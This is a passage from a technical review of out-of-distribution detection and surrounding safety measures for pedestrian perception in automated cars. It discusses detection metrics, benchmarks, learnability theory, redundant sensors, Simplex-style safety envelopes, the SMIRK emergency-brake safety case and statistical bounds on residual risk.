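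No such list is complete, and a mannequin will match "pedestrian" rather well. A vision-language model that is separate from the car's own perception network may also fail to flag inputs that are unfamiliar only to that network. The model has probably learned from many pictures of people in dark clothes at night, so it may rate such a person as an ordinary pedestrian. It then triggers no alarm, even though the car's network was trained on hardly any similar images and misses the person.

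### Frames, boxes and pixels

A detector that produces one score for the whole image is suited to detecting fog, nightfall or a dirty lens, which change most of the picture. Small objects hardly affect the score. A pedestrian 34 pixels high and 12 wide covers 0.04% of an image of 1,280 × 768 pixels. If the score measures how accurately an autoencoder reconstructs the image, getting every one of those pixels as wrong as possible would lower a score of 20 decibels only to 19.8.

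Per-object detection gives every box its own score, so it can flag the carriage and show where it is. But it can score only the boxes the perception function outputs. If the function draws no box around the person in dark clothes, per-object detection has no features to compare with the training data and raises no alarm. Per-object scores can reveal wrong classes and some ghost objects, but not a missed pedestrian, which is the most dangerous error. A second detector that boxes objects of any class would supply more candidates, though it can miss people too.

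Per-pixel detection avoids this gap by scoring every pixel, whether or not it belongs to a box. Ideally, cargo that has fallen onto the road would appear as a patch of high scores. The detector can still miss a dark coat if the network confidently labels its pixels as asphalt. Pixels along the edges of ordinary objects are often ambiguous, so the software has to separate these thin lines from real obstacles. Lidar could help at night. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) lists high spatial resolution and robustness to changing light among lidar's advantages for OOD detection.

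### What AUROC and FPR95 measure

Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a detector scores a random familiar input as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one, with ties counting half. For example, a detector might score three familiar images 9, 8 and 5 and two unfamiliar ones 6 and 3, where higher means more familiar. Of the six pairs of a familiar and an unfamiliar image, only the pair scored 5 and 6 is in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

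FPR95, the false positive rate at 95%, describes a detector's performance at a single threshold. Developers usually set that threshold to accept 95% of familiar inputs, and FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that it also accepts. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2022) instead sets the threshold to reject 95% of unfamiliar inputs and reports the share of familiar inputs that it also rejects. FPR95 figures from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same convention.

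Neither figure reflects how rare unfamiliar inputs are on the road. At ten frames a second, a camera records 36,000 frames an hour. A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar frames rejects the other 5%, causing about 1,800 false alarms an hour. If one frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar, an hour contains 3.6 such frames. A detector that catches 80% of them raises 2.9 correct alarms, so about 0.16% of its alarms are correct.

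For half of the alarms to be real, the same detector could raise only about three false alarms an hour, so it would have to accept 99.992% of familiar frames. Even a detector with a good AUROC may miss most unfamiliar frames at that setting. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar frames follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 catches 75% of unfamiliar frames at the usual threshold, but only 7% when limited to three false alarms an hour.

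A car can reduce false alarms by waiting for several alarms in a row before it reacts. Requiring five would cut false alarms to about one every four days of continuous driving if the errors were independent, but the real gain is smaller because an odd shadow lasts for many frames. Waiting also takes half a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 6.9 metres. Alarms are much more reliable when the change lasts. If a car arrives in a city where one frame in ten is unfamiliar, 64% of the same detector's alarms are real. Statistical methods can also set a threshold with a guaranteed false alarm rate under certain assumptions. How much a false alarm matters depends on whether the car brakes or only saves the frame.

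### Recent benchmarks

Li and colleagues tested 14 image classifiers trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Detectors that use the raw scores, including softmax confidence and energy, had an average FPR95 of over 60%. On average, they accepted most of the unfamiliar images even at a threshold that would cause 1,800 false alarms an hour.

Detection results depend heavily on what counts as unfamiliar. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) compares 21 detectors on 14 sets of unfamiliar photographs, all with the same strong classifier. On a set of plant photographs, the best detector had an FPR95 of 1.2%. The hardest set was the benchmark's own, which comes from images inside ImageNet's validation data. The comparison reports the best detector for each set separately. A car maker can't choose that way, because it has to install a detector before it knows what the car will meet.

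Some benchmarks also contain mistakes. If a supposedly unfamiliar photograph shows a familiar class, a detector that correctly accepts it gets a worse FPR95. According to *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026), Bitterwolf and colleagues found in 2023 that familiar objects appeared in more than half of the images in some widely used sets. The 2026 paper describes a second mistake, in which designers declare a class unfamiliar but leave its images in the data that define "familiar" for the detector. This can invert the scores and make a working detector appear to do worse than chance.

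Benchmarks for object detectors must also account for missed objects. Suppose a test contains 100 unfamiliar objects, the perception function draws boxes around ten, and the OOD detector flags nine of those. If the benchmark scores only boxes, the OOD detector scores 90%, but the car receives warnings about only 9% of the objects. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) applies metrics from open-set research, which studies how systems handle classes absent from their training, and sorts unfamiliar objects into "near", "far" and "farther".

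Many researchers test per-pixel methods for road scenes on obstacles. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) reviews such methods on two widely used benchmarks, the Obstacle Track of SegmentMeIfYouCan and LostAndFound-NoKnown. The original Lost and Found dataset covers small obstacles on the road. Another benchmark, Fishyscapes, inserts unfamiliar objects into existing street scenes. These hazards are realistic, but a detector could find every lost box on the road and still fail on a pedestrian in an unusual pose or poor light.

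### Four driving data sets

In 2024, Henriksson and colleagues tested whether an out-of-distribution detector still works when a car drives in places unlike those in its training data. They used three networks that label every pixel, all trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes mostly from German cities. For each pixel, they computed the Mahalanobis distance to the predicted class and discarded the prediction if the distance was too large. They then measured coverage, the share of pixels that keep a prediction, and risk, which is 1 minus the IoU of those pixels with the correct labels. As an example requirement, they set a maximum risk of 15% and a minimum coverage of 50%.

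These are the results for the network that did best outside Cityscapes. AUROC here measures how well the distance separates correct from incorrect pixels.

| Data | IoU without rejection | AUROC | Coverage at 15% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, new cities | 81% | 0.88 | 98.7% |
| KITTI-360, Karlsruhe | 75% | 0.79 | 93.5% |
| A2D2, south-east Germany | 69% | 0.69 | 42.7% |
| BDD100K, United States | 57% | 0.73 | 0.6% |
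| BDD100K, Israel | 57% | 0.69 | 0.1% |

In Karlsruhe, discarding 6.5% of the pixels cut the risk from 25% to 15%, but reaching 15% in the United States required discarding almost the whole image. The detector's scores became less reliable in the same places as the network's labels, where the car would need the detector most. For one of the other networks, stricter thresholds increased the risk on several data sets, because the detector discarded correctly labeled pixels first.

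The test favoured the method by trying 60 thresholds on each image separately, which a moving car cannot do. It was also harder than real driving in some ways, because the data sets differ in camera angle and labelling rules. A car driven from Germany to Israel keeps the same camera, and some of the "errors" may be disagreements between annotators.

Henriksson and colleagues (2022) tested three OOD detectors (softmax confidence, ODIN and OpenMax) on small general photographs instead of road scenes. They saved each of four networks every ten rounds of training and ran the detectors on every version. Among versions whose accuracy differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point, the detectors' AUROC varied by up to 10 points on one set of unfamiliar images and up to 20 on another. An engineer who retrains a car's perception network and sees the same accuracy as before therefore can't assume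 that the OOD detector still works.

With the VGG16 network, ODIN rated random noise as more familiar than real photographs, and its AUROC fell to 5.5%. The noise happened to activate the network more strongly than its training images did. With another network, ODIN separated the same kind of noise from photographs with an AUROC of 99.8%.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

A car needs to detect errors in its object list, and an unfamiliar input only suggests that there may be one. In the dawn experiment, the network was much less accurate on the unfamiliar images as a group. Within that group, however, it labeled images slightly less accurately when the autoencoder rebuilt them better. Sämann and Gross conclude that the rebuilding error alone is not enough to determine how accurate the network is on an image.

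Networks also make errors on familiar inputs. The Cityscapes images from new cities are about as familiar as test images can be, yet the IoU was only 81%. The holes that Hodge and colleagues describe in a network's learned region are errors of this kind.

How much this matters depends on what share of the errors occur on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a network misreads 1% of familiar frames and 30% of unfamiliar ones, and again one frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar. In an hour it misreads 360 familiar frames and one unfamiliar frame, so even a perfect OOD detector would flag only 0.3% of the errors. Errors on unfamiliar inputs may well be more dangerous, because they can last as long as the object is in view and testers have never examined them. But a low error rate on familiar inputs has to come from the perception function itself or from other safety measures.

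An alarm can also be undesirable when the network handles the unfamiliar input correctly. Li and colleagues observe that developers design networks to give the same answer when an image is shifted or slightly noisy. A detector that uses the network's output to detect such changes works against this design. They suggest that making the network handle mild changes is often better than flagging them.

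### Whether a detector can learn what it has never met

Developers train an OOD detector mainly or entirely on familiar data and expect it to flag anything unfamiliar. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), an extended version of their 2022 paper, Fang, Li and colleagues examine when this is possible. They call OOD detection learnable if some algorithm, given more and more familiar examples, gets arbitrarily close to the best available detector for every kind of unfamiliar input under consideration.

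Fang and colleagues prove that learning to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone is impossible in general if the same input can come from either a familiar or an unfamiliar source. The best decision for such an input depends on how often it comes from the unfamiliar source, and familiar examples contain no information about that. Learning can also be impossible under certain conditions when the two sources never overlap. For simple fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are so many possible images that the theorem is of little practical help to a car maker. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

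They also prove positive results, for example when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in content and style. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) extend these results in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They show that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is not enough, even with no limit on the number of training examples. It is enough if every unfamiliar input lies more than a distance τ from every familiar one. A detector can then accept whatever lies within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it wrongly rejects fewer familiar ones as the number of examples grows. If the familiar inputs also lie within a region of limited size, the researchers can state in advance how many examples suffice.

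Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data have helpful properties of this kind. This is a fair reply to the claim that the impossibility theorems prove OOD detection can't work. A good network's features probably have a gap between a deer and a car. A gap between a pedestrian and a mannequin, or between a crouching child and a bag of rubbish at night, is less plausible, and nobody can measure the gap to objects that have not yet appeared.

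### The wrong-question critique

Li and colleagues make the more practical objection that distance and confidence detectors do not directly measure whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. Distance detectors measure whether its features are far from those in training, and confidence detectors measure whether the network is uncertain which known class to choose. Neither property always indicates a different distribution. A photograph that shows both a desk and a chair is familiar, but a network that must choose one label will rightly have low confidence. Confidence detectors reached an AUROC of only about 0.6 in distinguishing such photographs from unfamiliar ones. The networks were also as confident about pictures of striped textures, which belong to no known class, as about familiar images.

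They then tested the usual remedies:

- Training a network to be unsure about a collection of unfamiliar images improved detection on most benchmarks. But it lowered accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes in altered images.
- An extra class for "anything else" worked only for things similar to its training examples. A network learned to tell keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else". It then recognised bottles and cans as "anything else", but not hamsters and mice.
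- For an ensemble-like method, more familiar data made detection worse. With enough data, the possible versions of the network agree with each other, including on unfamiliar inputs.
- Larger models helped slowly. Even with a very large one trained on internet-scale data, some unfamiliar images in a hard benchmark had features indistinguishable from those of familiar ones. By the researchers' estimate, this alone kept the best possible AUROC below 0.95.

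Li and colleagues argue that modelling the familiar distribution p(x) and flagging improbable inputs is not enough, because the probability that an input is unfamiliar also depends on what unfamiliar inputs look like. In their one-dimensional example, familiar values follow a bell curve around 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector with a perfect model of the familiar curve that flags improbable values has an AUROC of 0.86, because it also flags values far below 0, which are almost certainly familiar. A detector that flags high values reaches 0.92, but its designer has to know which side the unfamiliar values are on.

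Li and colleagues therefore want methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. This is hard for driving because, as they write, unfamiliar inputs on the road are different each time, so developers cannot collect representative examples. They identify real errors in existing methods but do not supply a better detector for cars.

Its defenders can also argue that a detector may be useful even if it doesn't measure familiarity. A network that is unsure whether a shape is a pedestrian or a cyclist may be facing a familiar scene, but the planning software still benefits from knowing that the label is doubtful. In the Cityscapes test by Henriksson and colleagues, distance separated correctly classified pixels from incorrectly classified ones with an AUROC of 0.88. This argument is weaker far from where the network was trained, since the AUROC was only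 0.73 in the United States. Developers can also use an imperfect detector where mistakes do little harm. Nitsch and colleagues suggest searching thousands of hours of recordings for rare hazards, such as a flat truck tyre on a motorway, and adding them to the training data.

### A specification for "unfamiliar"

Cheng and colleagues remark that machine-learning researchers define "out-of-distribution" (OOD) ambiguously, and defining it more exactly is difficult for the same reasons as defining a pedestrian. If developers had a complete definition of "unfamiliar", they could at least verify the OOD detector, even without a definition of "pedestrian".

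The pixel-by-pixel distance between an image and its nearest training image is a poor measure of how unfamiliar the image is. In a greyscale street image of 1,280 × 768 pixels with values between 0 and 1, brightening every pixel by 0.02, which few people would notice, moves the image a Euclidean distance of 19.8. Adding a distant pedestrian, who changes 408 pixels by 0.5 each, moves it only 10.1. If the original image is in the training set and remains the nearest match, the slightly brighter street counts as about twice as unfamiliar as the street with an extra person.

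Developers measure the distance d between learned features, which ignore brightness and respond to people. But this makes "unfamiliar" depend on the network that the detector is supposed to check. If the network has no feature for wheelchairs, a wheelchair user may count as familiar. The rule "raise an alarm if d > 3" is precise enough for a computer to check whether the software follows it, but there is no independent definition of "unfamiliar" to show that the rule picks out the right images.

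Engineers can write partial specifications for the detector too. They can require, for instance, that it raise an alarm within two seconds when visibility falls below 50 metres, or that it flag 90% of the electric scooters in a test set recorded before the network was trained on scooters. Each requirement covers a condition that somebody has already thought of, and engineers could usually add training images for it as well. For objects nobody has thought of, they have to test with stand-ins, as Nitsch and colleagues did with ImageNet photographs, and the result applies to those stand-ins.

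## Safety measures around an imperfect detector

Pedestrian detectors and OOD detectors both miss some of what they should find. A car can still avoid harming a pedestrian its detector missed if another part of the car compensates for the error. Engineers therefore add safety measures, which prevent or limit the harm from a component's errors. Using several measures together helps most when the others catch most of the errors that any one of them misses.

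### Two detectors and a shared cause

Suppose a camera detector and a lidar detector each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and the car brakes if either reports someone. If the misses are independent, both detectors miss the same pedestrian one time in a million. But if a tenth of each detector's misses have a shared cause, such as a van hiding the pedestrian, both miss about one pedestrian in 10,000, a hundred times as many.

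Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give a general formula. If each detector misses with a small probability *p*, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

P(both miss) ≈ ρp + p²

With ρ = 0.1 and p = 0.001, the first term is 0.0001 and the second only 0.000001, so nearly all the joint misses come from the correlation.

The measured correlation ρ between the errors of two neural networks classifying handwritten letters or small photographs was between 0.57 and 0.74, even when the networks differed in training data, architecture and starting weights. At ρ = 0.6, the second detector in the example would reduce misses only from one in 1,000 to about one in 1,700. Separate training data lowered the correlation for letters from 0.71 to 0.58 but also made each network less accurate. The published figures imply that both networks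 were wrong on about 6.5% of letters with or without separate data. Training the networks to fail on different images could remove the correlation, but this also made them less accurate. Showing the networks different views of the same three-dimensional digit helped more, but their errors remained correlated.

These experiments used toy images rather than data from car sensors, and a camera and a radar may well fail more independently. The results are still a good reason to measure independence instead of assuming it. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a case where diverse sensors help, in which direct sunlight blinds the camera while the radar keeps measuring distances. It also describes faults that diverse sensors don't protect against. Software can freeze or delay the data before the car combines it, and a calibration error can shift one sensor's measurements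 while every sensor appears to be working. Adding a second network to the same camera protects against even less. It can correct mistakes peculiar to the first network, but it can't detect a person who doesn't appear in the image.

The rule for combining detectors matters too. If the car brakes when either detector reports a pedestrian, it also brakes for the false detections of both. Requiring both to agree prevents most of this false braking, but the car then misses about one pedestrian in 500.

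### Plausibility checks and tracking

Plausibility rules, such as the height limit discussed earlier, catch impossible entries in the object list but miss errors that look normal. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) describes a simple monitor that checks positions and speeds before the car uses them to calculate safe distances. A speed error of about 3 metres per second is enough to confuse a standing pedestrian with a moving one. The monitor cannot find missed or ghost objects from the list alone, so it also needs a second sensor and a grid that records which patches of ground are occupied.

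Tracking software links detections from frame to frame and keeps tracking a person whom the detector briefly misses, so engineers can tolerate some misses. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) allows a detector to miss a pedestrian in at most one frame in five, because the next component ignores changes that last a single frame.

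Tracking does not help with a person who was never added to the list of tracked objects, and it helps little when misses persist. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) distinguishes misses in which the sensor provides no information about an object from those in which the algorithm fails to use that information. Either kind can last for many frames, for example when a van hides a person from the sensor or when the network fails to recognize a person in a dark coat.

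### The time a monitor needs

Many monitors wait for several suspicious frames before raising an alarm, to avoid false alarms. Cheng and colleagues warn that the car keeps moving between the perception error and the alarm. At ten frames a second, a monitor that requires ten frames delays braking by one second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 13.9 metres.

The emergency brake in the earlier example needed 20 metres, but with this monitor it needs 34. If the detector misses someone who appears 20 metres ahead and the car relies on the monitor, the car reaches the person at full speed. With a five-frame monitor, the car brakes before the impact but still hits the person at about 35 km/h.

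Yuhas and Easwaran (2023) note in *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* that a longer response time can make an OOD detector more accurate but worsen the performance of the network it protects, because both share the car's limited hardware. Tuning the detector alone could therefore improve its score while making the car more dangerous. They chose the settings of both together to minimise risk, which combines how often failures occur with how severe they are. For a camera-based emergency brake, this cut the risk by 42.3% without using more computing resources.

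### Limits on what the car may do

A safety envelope is a set of limits on the car's actions. Separate software enforces these limits, whatever the main driving software proposes. Mobileye's safe distances are one example. Such limits catch dangerous plans, but they do not protect a pedestrian who is missing from the object list that both programs use.

*Perception Simplex* (2022) addresses this gap with a separate lidar algorithm that detects solid obstacles without classifying them. If the main software misses an obstacle and the car is at risk of hitting it, the safety software stops the car. Like Salay and Czarnecki's requirement to detect obstacles within ten metres, this avoids having to define a pedestrian.

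Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, explain what the lidar algorithm guarantees. It always detects an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* if

y ≥ kx + b

where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm. With invented values of k = 0.02 and b = 0.1 metres, the guarantee covers a crouching child 0.7 metres tall up to 30 metres away, and a standing adult much further. Engineers can use such distances to calculate a speed from which the car can always stop in time.

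The proof assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are stationary, though it also holds for obstacles moving away from the car. Bansal and colleagues call road users who cross the car's path an open problem. The guarantee therefore covers a person standing in the lane but not one walking into it, the most important case in a city.

Perception Simplex also brakes for obstacles beside the car's path. Bansal and colleagues reduce this braking with a learned lane detector. The car brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, releases the throttle for one in the next lane and ignores the rest. A second addition sends the obstacle's position to the planning software so that the car can drive around it. The car stops only if this produces no safe path.

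Designers normally keep learned outputs out of safety software. Bansal and colleagues prove that the safety software can use the lane detector and keep the original guarantee if neither the lane detector nor the obstacle detector depends on the other's output. If both detectors fail, the car is less safe than under Perception Simplex. They also prove that the safety software must not use the output of an earlier step on which the obstacle detector depends, since one fault could then disable both the detector and the safety software. In their simulated car, however, a single end-to-end network produces both the lanes and the obstacles from the same sensor data, so one confusing scene could make both wrong even though neither output depends on the other.

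### Slowing down and stopping

When an alarm persists, the car can switch to a degraded mode, for example by driving more slowly and not changing lanes. Its stopping distance at 30 km/h is less than half that at 50 km/h. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) calls for this kind of gradual reduction, a return to full operation once the cause has gone, and a record of the situation that engineers can use in later versions.

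If slowing down is not enough, the car must reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) divides the argument that a car can safely leave its ODD into separate claims that the car monitors the conditions, recognises the exit and carries out the stopping manoeuvre. The paper suggests tracking how often the car fails to recognise snowfall and how often a manoeuvre ends in a safe stop. If a car recognises 95% of exits, starts the manoeuvre in 99% of those cases and completes 98% of the manoeuvres, it stops safely in about 92% of exits.

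These measures work against lasting problems that a monitor can recognise. They are too slow to help when someone steps off the kerb. Stopping also requires perception, so a car with a dirty camera may need that camera to find a safe place to stop.

### Three uses for an unfamiliar input

OOD detection can support a safety argument before release as well as on the road. Henriksson, Ursing and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection as Support for Autonomous Driving Safety Lifecycle*, propose three uses:

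- **A release criterion.** Engineers count how often the car meets unfamiliar inputs and use the result to help decide whether the software is ready.
- **A guide to widening the ODD.** Unfamiliar recordings show where the training data are thin, and engineers add them before allowing the car into new conditions.
- **A runtime trigger.** After a sequence of unfamiliar inputs, the car considers stopping in a minimal risk condition.

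The first use has a weakness, because a low count may mean either that the car is ready or that the OOD detector is poor. The second tolerates errors best, since a false alarm wastes only an engineer's time. The third requires a fast and reliable alarm.

Henriksson's doctoral thesis, *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning* (2023), describes the proposal as a vision and leaves the detector's role in a safety argument to future work. Tests since then have covered only parts of it. Henriksson and colleagues came closest to a release test when they compared driving data sets. Their example requirement would have approved the best network for Karlsruhe and rejected it for the United States. But they needed labelled images to measure the risk, so they did not test counting unfamiliar inputs. Yuhas and Easwaran tested a runtime monitor, but for emergency braking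 rather than a controlled stop.

In their 2025 review, Hodge and colleagues include the release criterion and say that developers need to plan how to respond to each alarm, both immediately and in later updates. *A Unified Benchmark for Out of Distribution Detection for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) finds that earlier driving studies examined few types of detector under limited conditions. None of these works covers all three uses throughout the development of a real car.

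### SMIRK, a complete safety case in simulation

SMIRK, the pedestrian emergency brake introduced at the start, is an example of a complete system with a built-in OOD check. Borg and colleagues published its safety case with the code and data. They followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York that requires 34 pieces of documentation and evidence.

The operational design domain was kept very small. The car drives on a rural road in clear daylight at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. A missed pedestrian was rated the more severe hazard, but the out-of-distribution check was added because braking when no pedestrian is there can also be fatal, and the driver has no chance to prevent it.

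When SMIRK's network reports a pedestrian on a collision course, an autoencoder reconstructs the part of the image around the bounding box. If the reconstruction error is too large, SMIRK treats the object as unfamiliar and does not brake for it. A last check applies rules such as "pedestrians do not fly". SMIRK brakes only if the detection passes every stage, which reduces braking for false detections, but any stage can also reject a real pedestrian.

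The simulator supplied eight human figures and five simple shapes. Borg and colleagues trained the network on three of the figures and kept others for independent verification: a woman in business clothes, a child, a male construction worker, a cube and a pyramid. These are the main results on the verification images:

| Measure | Limit | Without OOD check | With OOD check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a correct detection, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
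| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image, within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% or 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The last row has two limits because the paper is inconsistent. The written requirement allows at most 1% of sequences to contain two or more misses, but the results apply a limit of 3%. SMIRK with its OOD check meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit.

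Within 80 metres, the OOD check reduced false positives from 330 to 23 but raised missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. Of the 2,762 additional misses, 2,546 (92%) were images of the construction worker, whose appearance was not in the training data. The autoencoder worked as designed when it flagged the worker as unfamiliar, but this made SMIRK reject a person whom the network had detected. Once SMIRK rejects an object, it treats that object as unfamiliar for the rest of the encounter, so a single wrong rejection can cancel the braking altogether.

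About half of the original false positives were also children whose boxes overlapped too little with the correct ones, so braking for them would have been right. The check did reject every cube and pyramid.

The researchers then ran the whole system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians and 13 with simple shapes. SMIRK braked for every pedestrian at the first opportunity, avoiding 23 of the 25 collisions, and did not brake for any of the shapes. In one of the two remaining collisions, a pedestrian started only 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 58 km/h, so braking barely reduced the car's speed. A better detector would not have prevented that collision. The construction worker appeared in only four scenarios, too few to show how often the OOD check would reject him in a full encounter.

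Borg and colleagues concluded that SMIRK met its requirements, and they drew several lessons from the work:

- Nothing appears in a simulator unless someone adds it, so their examples of things that are not pedestrians had very little variety.
- Comparing whole images might reveal nightfall or fog but did not separate shapes from pedestrians, so they applied the autoencoder to the area around each box.
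- The autoencoder was unreliable for objects closer than ten metres, and they switched it off there.
- Teams need to agree on what counts as a false positive and on which measure they use to choose between trained networks, because that choice already trades one kind of error against another.

SMIRK is a demonstrator, and its developers state that nobody should use it in a real vehicle. They also found that industrial partners were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might imply liability. SMIRK's main value is that outsiders can check the argument, including the disagreement between the two limits.

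### Changing the detector itself

SMIRK adds checks around an unmodified standard network. Feifel (2025) changes the network itself in *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks*, a University of Oldenburg dissertation. Feifel argues that developers cannot make a safety argument for pedestrian detection because they lack methods and metrics that provide verifiable evidence. In one example, specks of noise in a street photograph make a detector miss the pedestrian directly in front of the car.

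Feifel's network learns to recognise concepts such as body parts. Training pushes the internal values for the same concept close together and those for different concepts apart, so a developer can see which body parts support a detection and measure how clearly the network separates them. Feifel trained the network on labelled synthetic images and unlabelled real ones, and reports that it adapted to real scenes. The evaluation gives more weight to safety-critical pedestrians, such as someone crossing in front of the car, than to a person on a distant bench.

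The body-part check resembles Salay and Czarnecki's attempt to define a pedestrian by legs, arms, torso and head, but the network learns from examples what each part looks like, so the check does not supply the missing specification. It may help engineers find out why a detector failed. SMIRK's autoencoder cannot do this, because a large rebuilding error does not show what was unusual. However, SMIRK's safety case traces how errors affect braking and collisions. The two approaches could be combined. A body-part check might have recognised the construction worker as a person despite the unfamiliar clothes.

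### What caution costs

SMIRK accepts more missed pedestrians in return for fewer false detections, and whether this trade is a good one depends on who else can prevent the harm. It is reasonable in an assistance system because the driver can make up for a miss. Nobody can do so in a driverless car, so an alarm about an unfamiliar object should normally make the car more careful rather than cancel the braking.

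But driving more cautiously can also cause crashes. Suppose a car at 50 km/h brakes at 8 metres per second squared for an object that isn't there. The car behind is following one second later at the same speed, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react before braking at the same rate. It hits the first car at about 38 km/h. If the first car slows at only 3 metres per second squared, the driver behind can stop in time by braking at 8.

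Gentle braking while the software checks an alarm is therefore a useful compromise. If the alarm proves real after one second, the car has already slowed to 39 km/h and stops about six metres earlier than if it had kept its original speed while waiting. Uber's software in Tempe, by contrast, did not slow the car during its one-second delay.

Needless stops also add up across a fleet. If 1,000 robotaxis each drive ten hours a day and stop needlessly once every 1,000 hours of driving, they block a city lane ten times a day. On a motorway, a car that stops in its lane is an obstacle to the traffic behind it, so the safest response to an alarm may be to continue slowly to the next exit.

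Safety analyses do not always include this harm. Gauerhof and colleagues assume that anyone within a metre of a crossing intends to cross, which they acknowledge may cause unnecessary stops, but they exclude a requirement against such stops from their analysis. SMIRK's developers reused most of those requirements and added ghost braking as a separate hazard. Their results therefore show how many more pedestrians the system missed as a result of reducing false positives.

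## Statistical evidence that the remaining risk is low enough

Developers who have added safety measures around a detector still have to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. They set a limit on harm, work out how often the detector can fail without exceeding it, and test whether the detector fails less often than that.

### From a limit on injuries to a limit on misses

Manufacturers often take the limit from human drivers. In BMW's framework, Werling and colleagues require the automated car to injure people less often per hour than human drivers do, with a safety factor on top. They leave out crashes that other road users cause and the car cannot prevent. Each hazardous scenario gets a share of the total, which they break down as

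injuries per hour = λ · p_b · p_c · p_i

Here λ is the number of times per hour that the scenario occurs, p_b the probability that the car reacts wrongly, p_c the probability that a collision follows, and p_i the probability that the collision causes an injury of a given severity.

In their example, which uses illustrative numbers, another vehicle has stopped partly in the car's lane. The car meets this situation once every 50 hours, a wrong reaction always leads to a collision, and one collision in ten is fatal. If the scenario may cause at most one fatal crash in a billion hours, then

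p_b = 10⁻⁹ / (0.02 · 1 · 0.1) = 5 · 10⁻⁷

so the car may fail in one encounter out of two million. Perception must be at least that reliable, because the car cannot avoid a vehicle it has not detected.

Needless braking can be treated the same way. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from ISO 21448 in which an emergency brake may brake needlessly no more often than human drivers have rear-end collisions. This limit is cautious, since most needless braking harms nobody. Suppose the limit is instead one injury in 10 million kilometres. If another car is close behind in one in ten cases, its driver fails to stop in one in ten of those, and one in ten of the resulting collisions injures someone, the car may brake needlessly once every 10,000 kilometres. Together, the three factors make the limit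 a thousand times less strict, so an error in any of them matters a great deal.

The factors may also depend on each other. Werling and colleagues point out that rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and lengthens the braking distance. Suppose it rains 10% of the time. On dry roads the car detects 1% of obstacles late and hits 10% of those, while in rain it detects 10% late and hits 50% of those. Averaging each rate over wet and dry conditions and then multiplying gives 0.019 × 0.14, or about 0.27% of obstacles hit. The correct figure is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.59%, more than twice as high.

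The total also leaves out any scenario that nobody has listed. Werling and colleagues know of no method that can be said to find every scenario, even for a function limited to motorway traffic jams.

### How many trials without a failure

Suppose a detector may fail in at most a share α of encounters. If its true failure rate were exactly α, it would pass *n* independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − α)ⁿ. A tester who accepts a probability δ of approving a detector that bad needs

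(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − α), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the zero-failure bound:

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

With δ = 0.05, which corresponds to 95% confidence, the bound gives:

| Permitted failure rate α | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 |
| 0.01 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 |
| 5 · 10⁻⁷ | About 6 million |

For small α, the required number of failure-free trials is close to 3/α, or six million for the blocked lane. Werling and colleagues give about two million because they use a Bayesian average, (failures + 1) / (trials + 2), which estimates the failure rate instead of setting a 95% upper limit on it. Neither number is practical on a test track, so they test the sensors separately and combine the results, as in their pedestrian example.

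The bound applies only if the trials are independent and resemble the encounters the car will have. Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, write the step from a test result to real performance as an implication:

E(s) > test target ⇒ P( G(i, M(i)) ) > required performance

E(s) is the score on the test sample *s*, M(i) is the network's output for an input *i*, and G is the safety requirement on that output. To justify the arrow, developers must argue that the sample is representative, that it can expose the relevant faults, and that the result extends to unknown triggering conditions.

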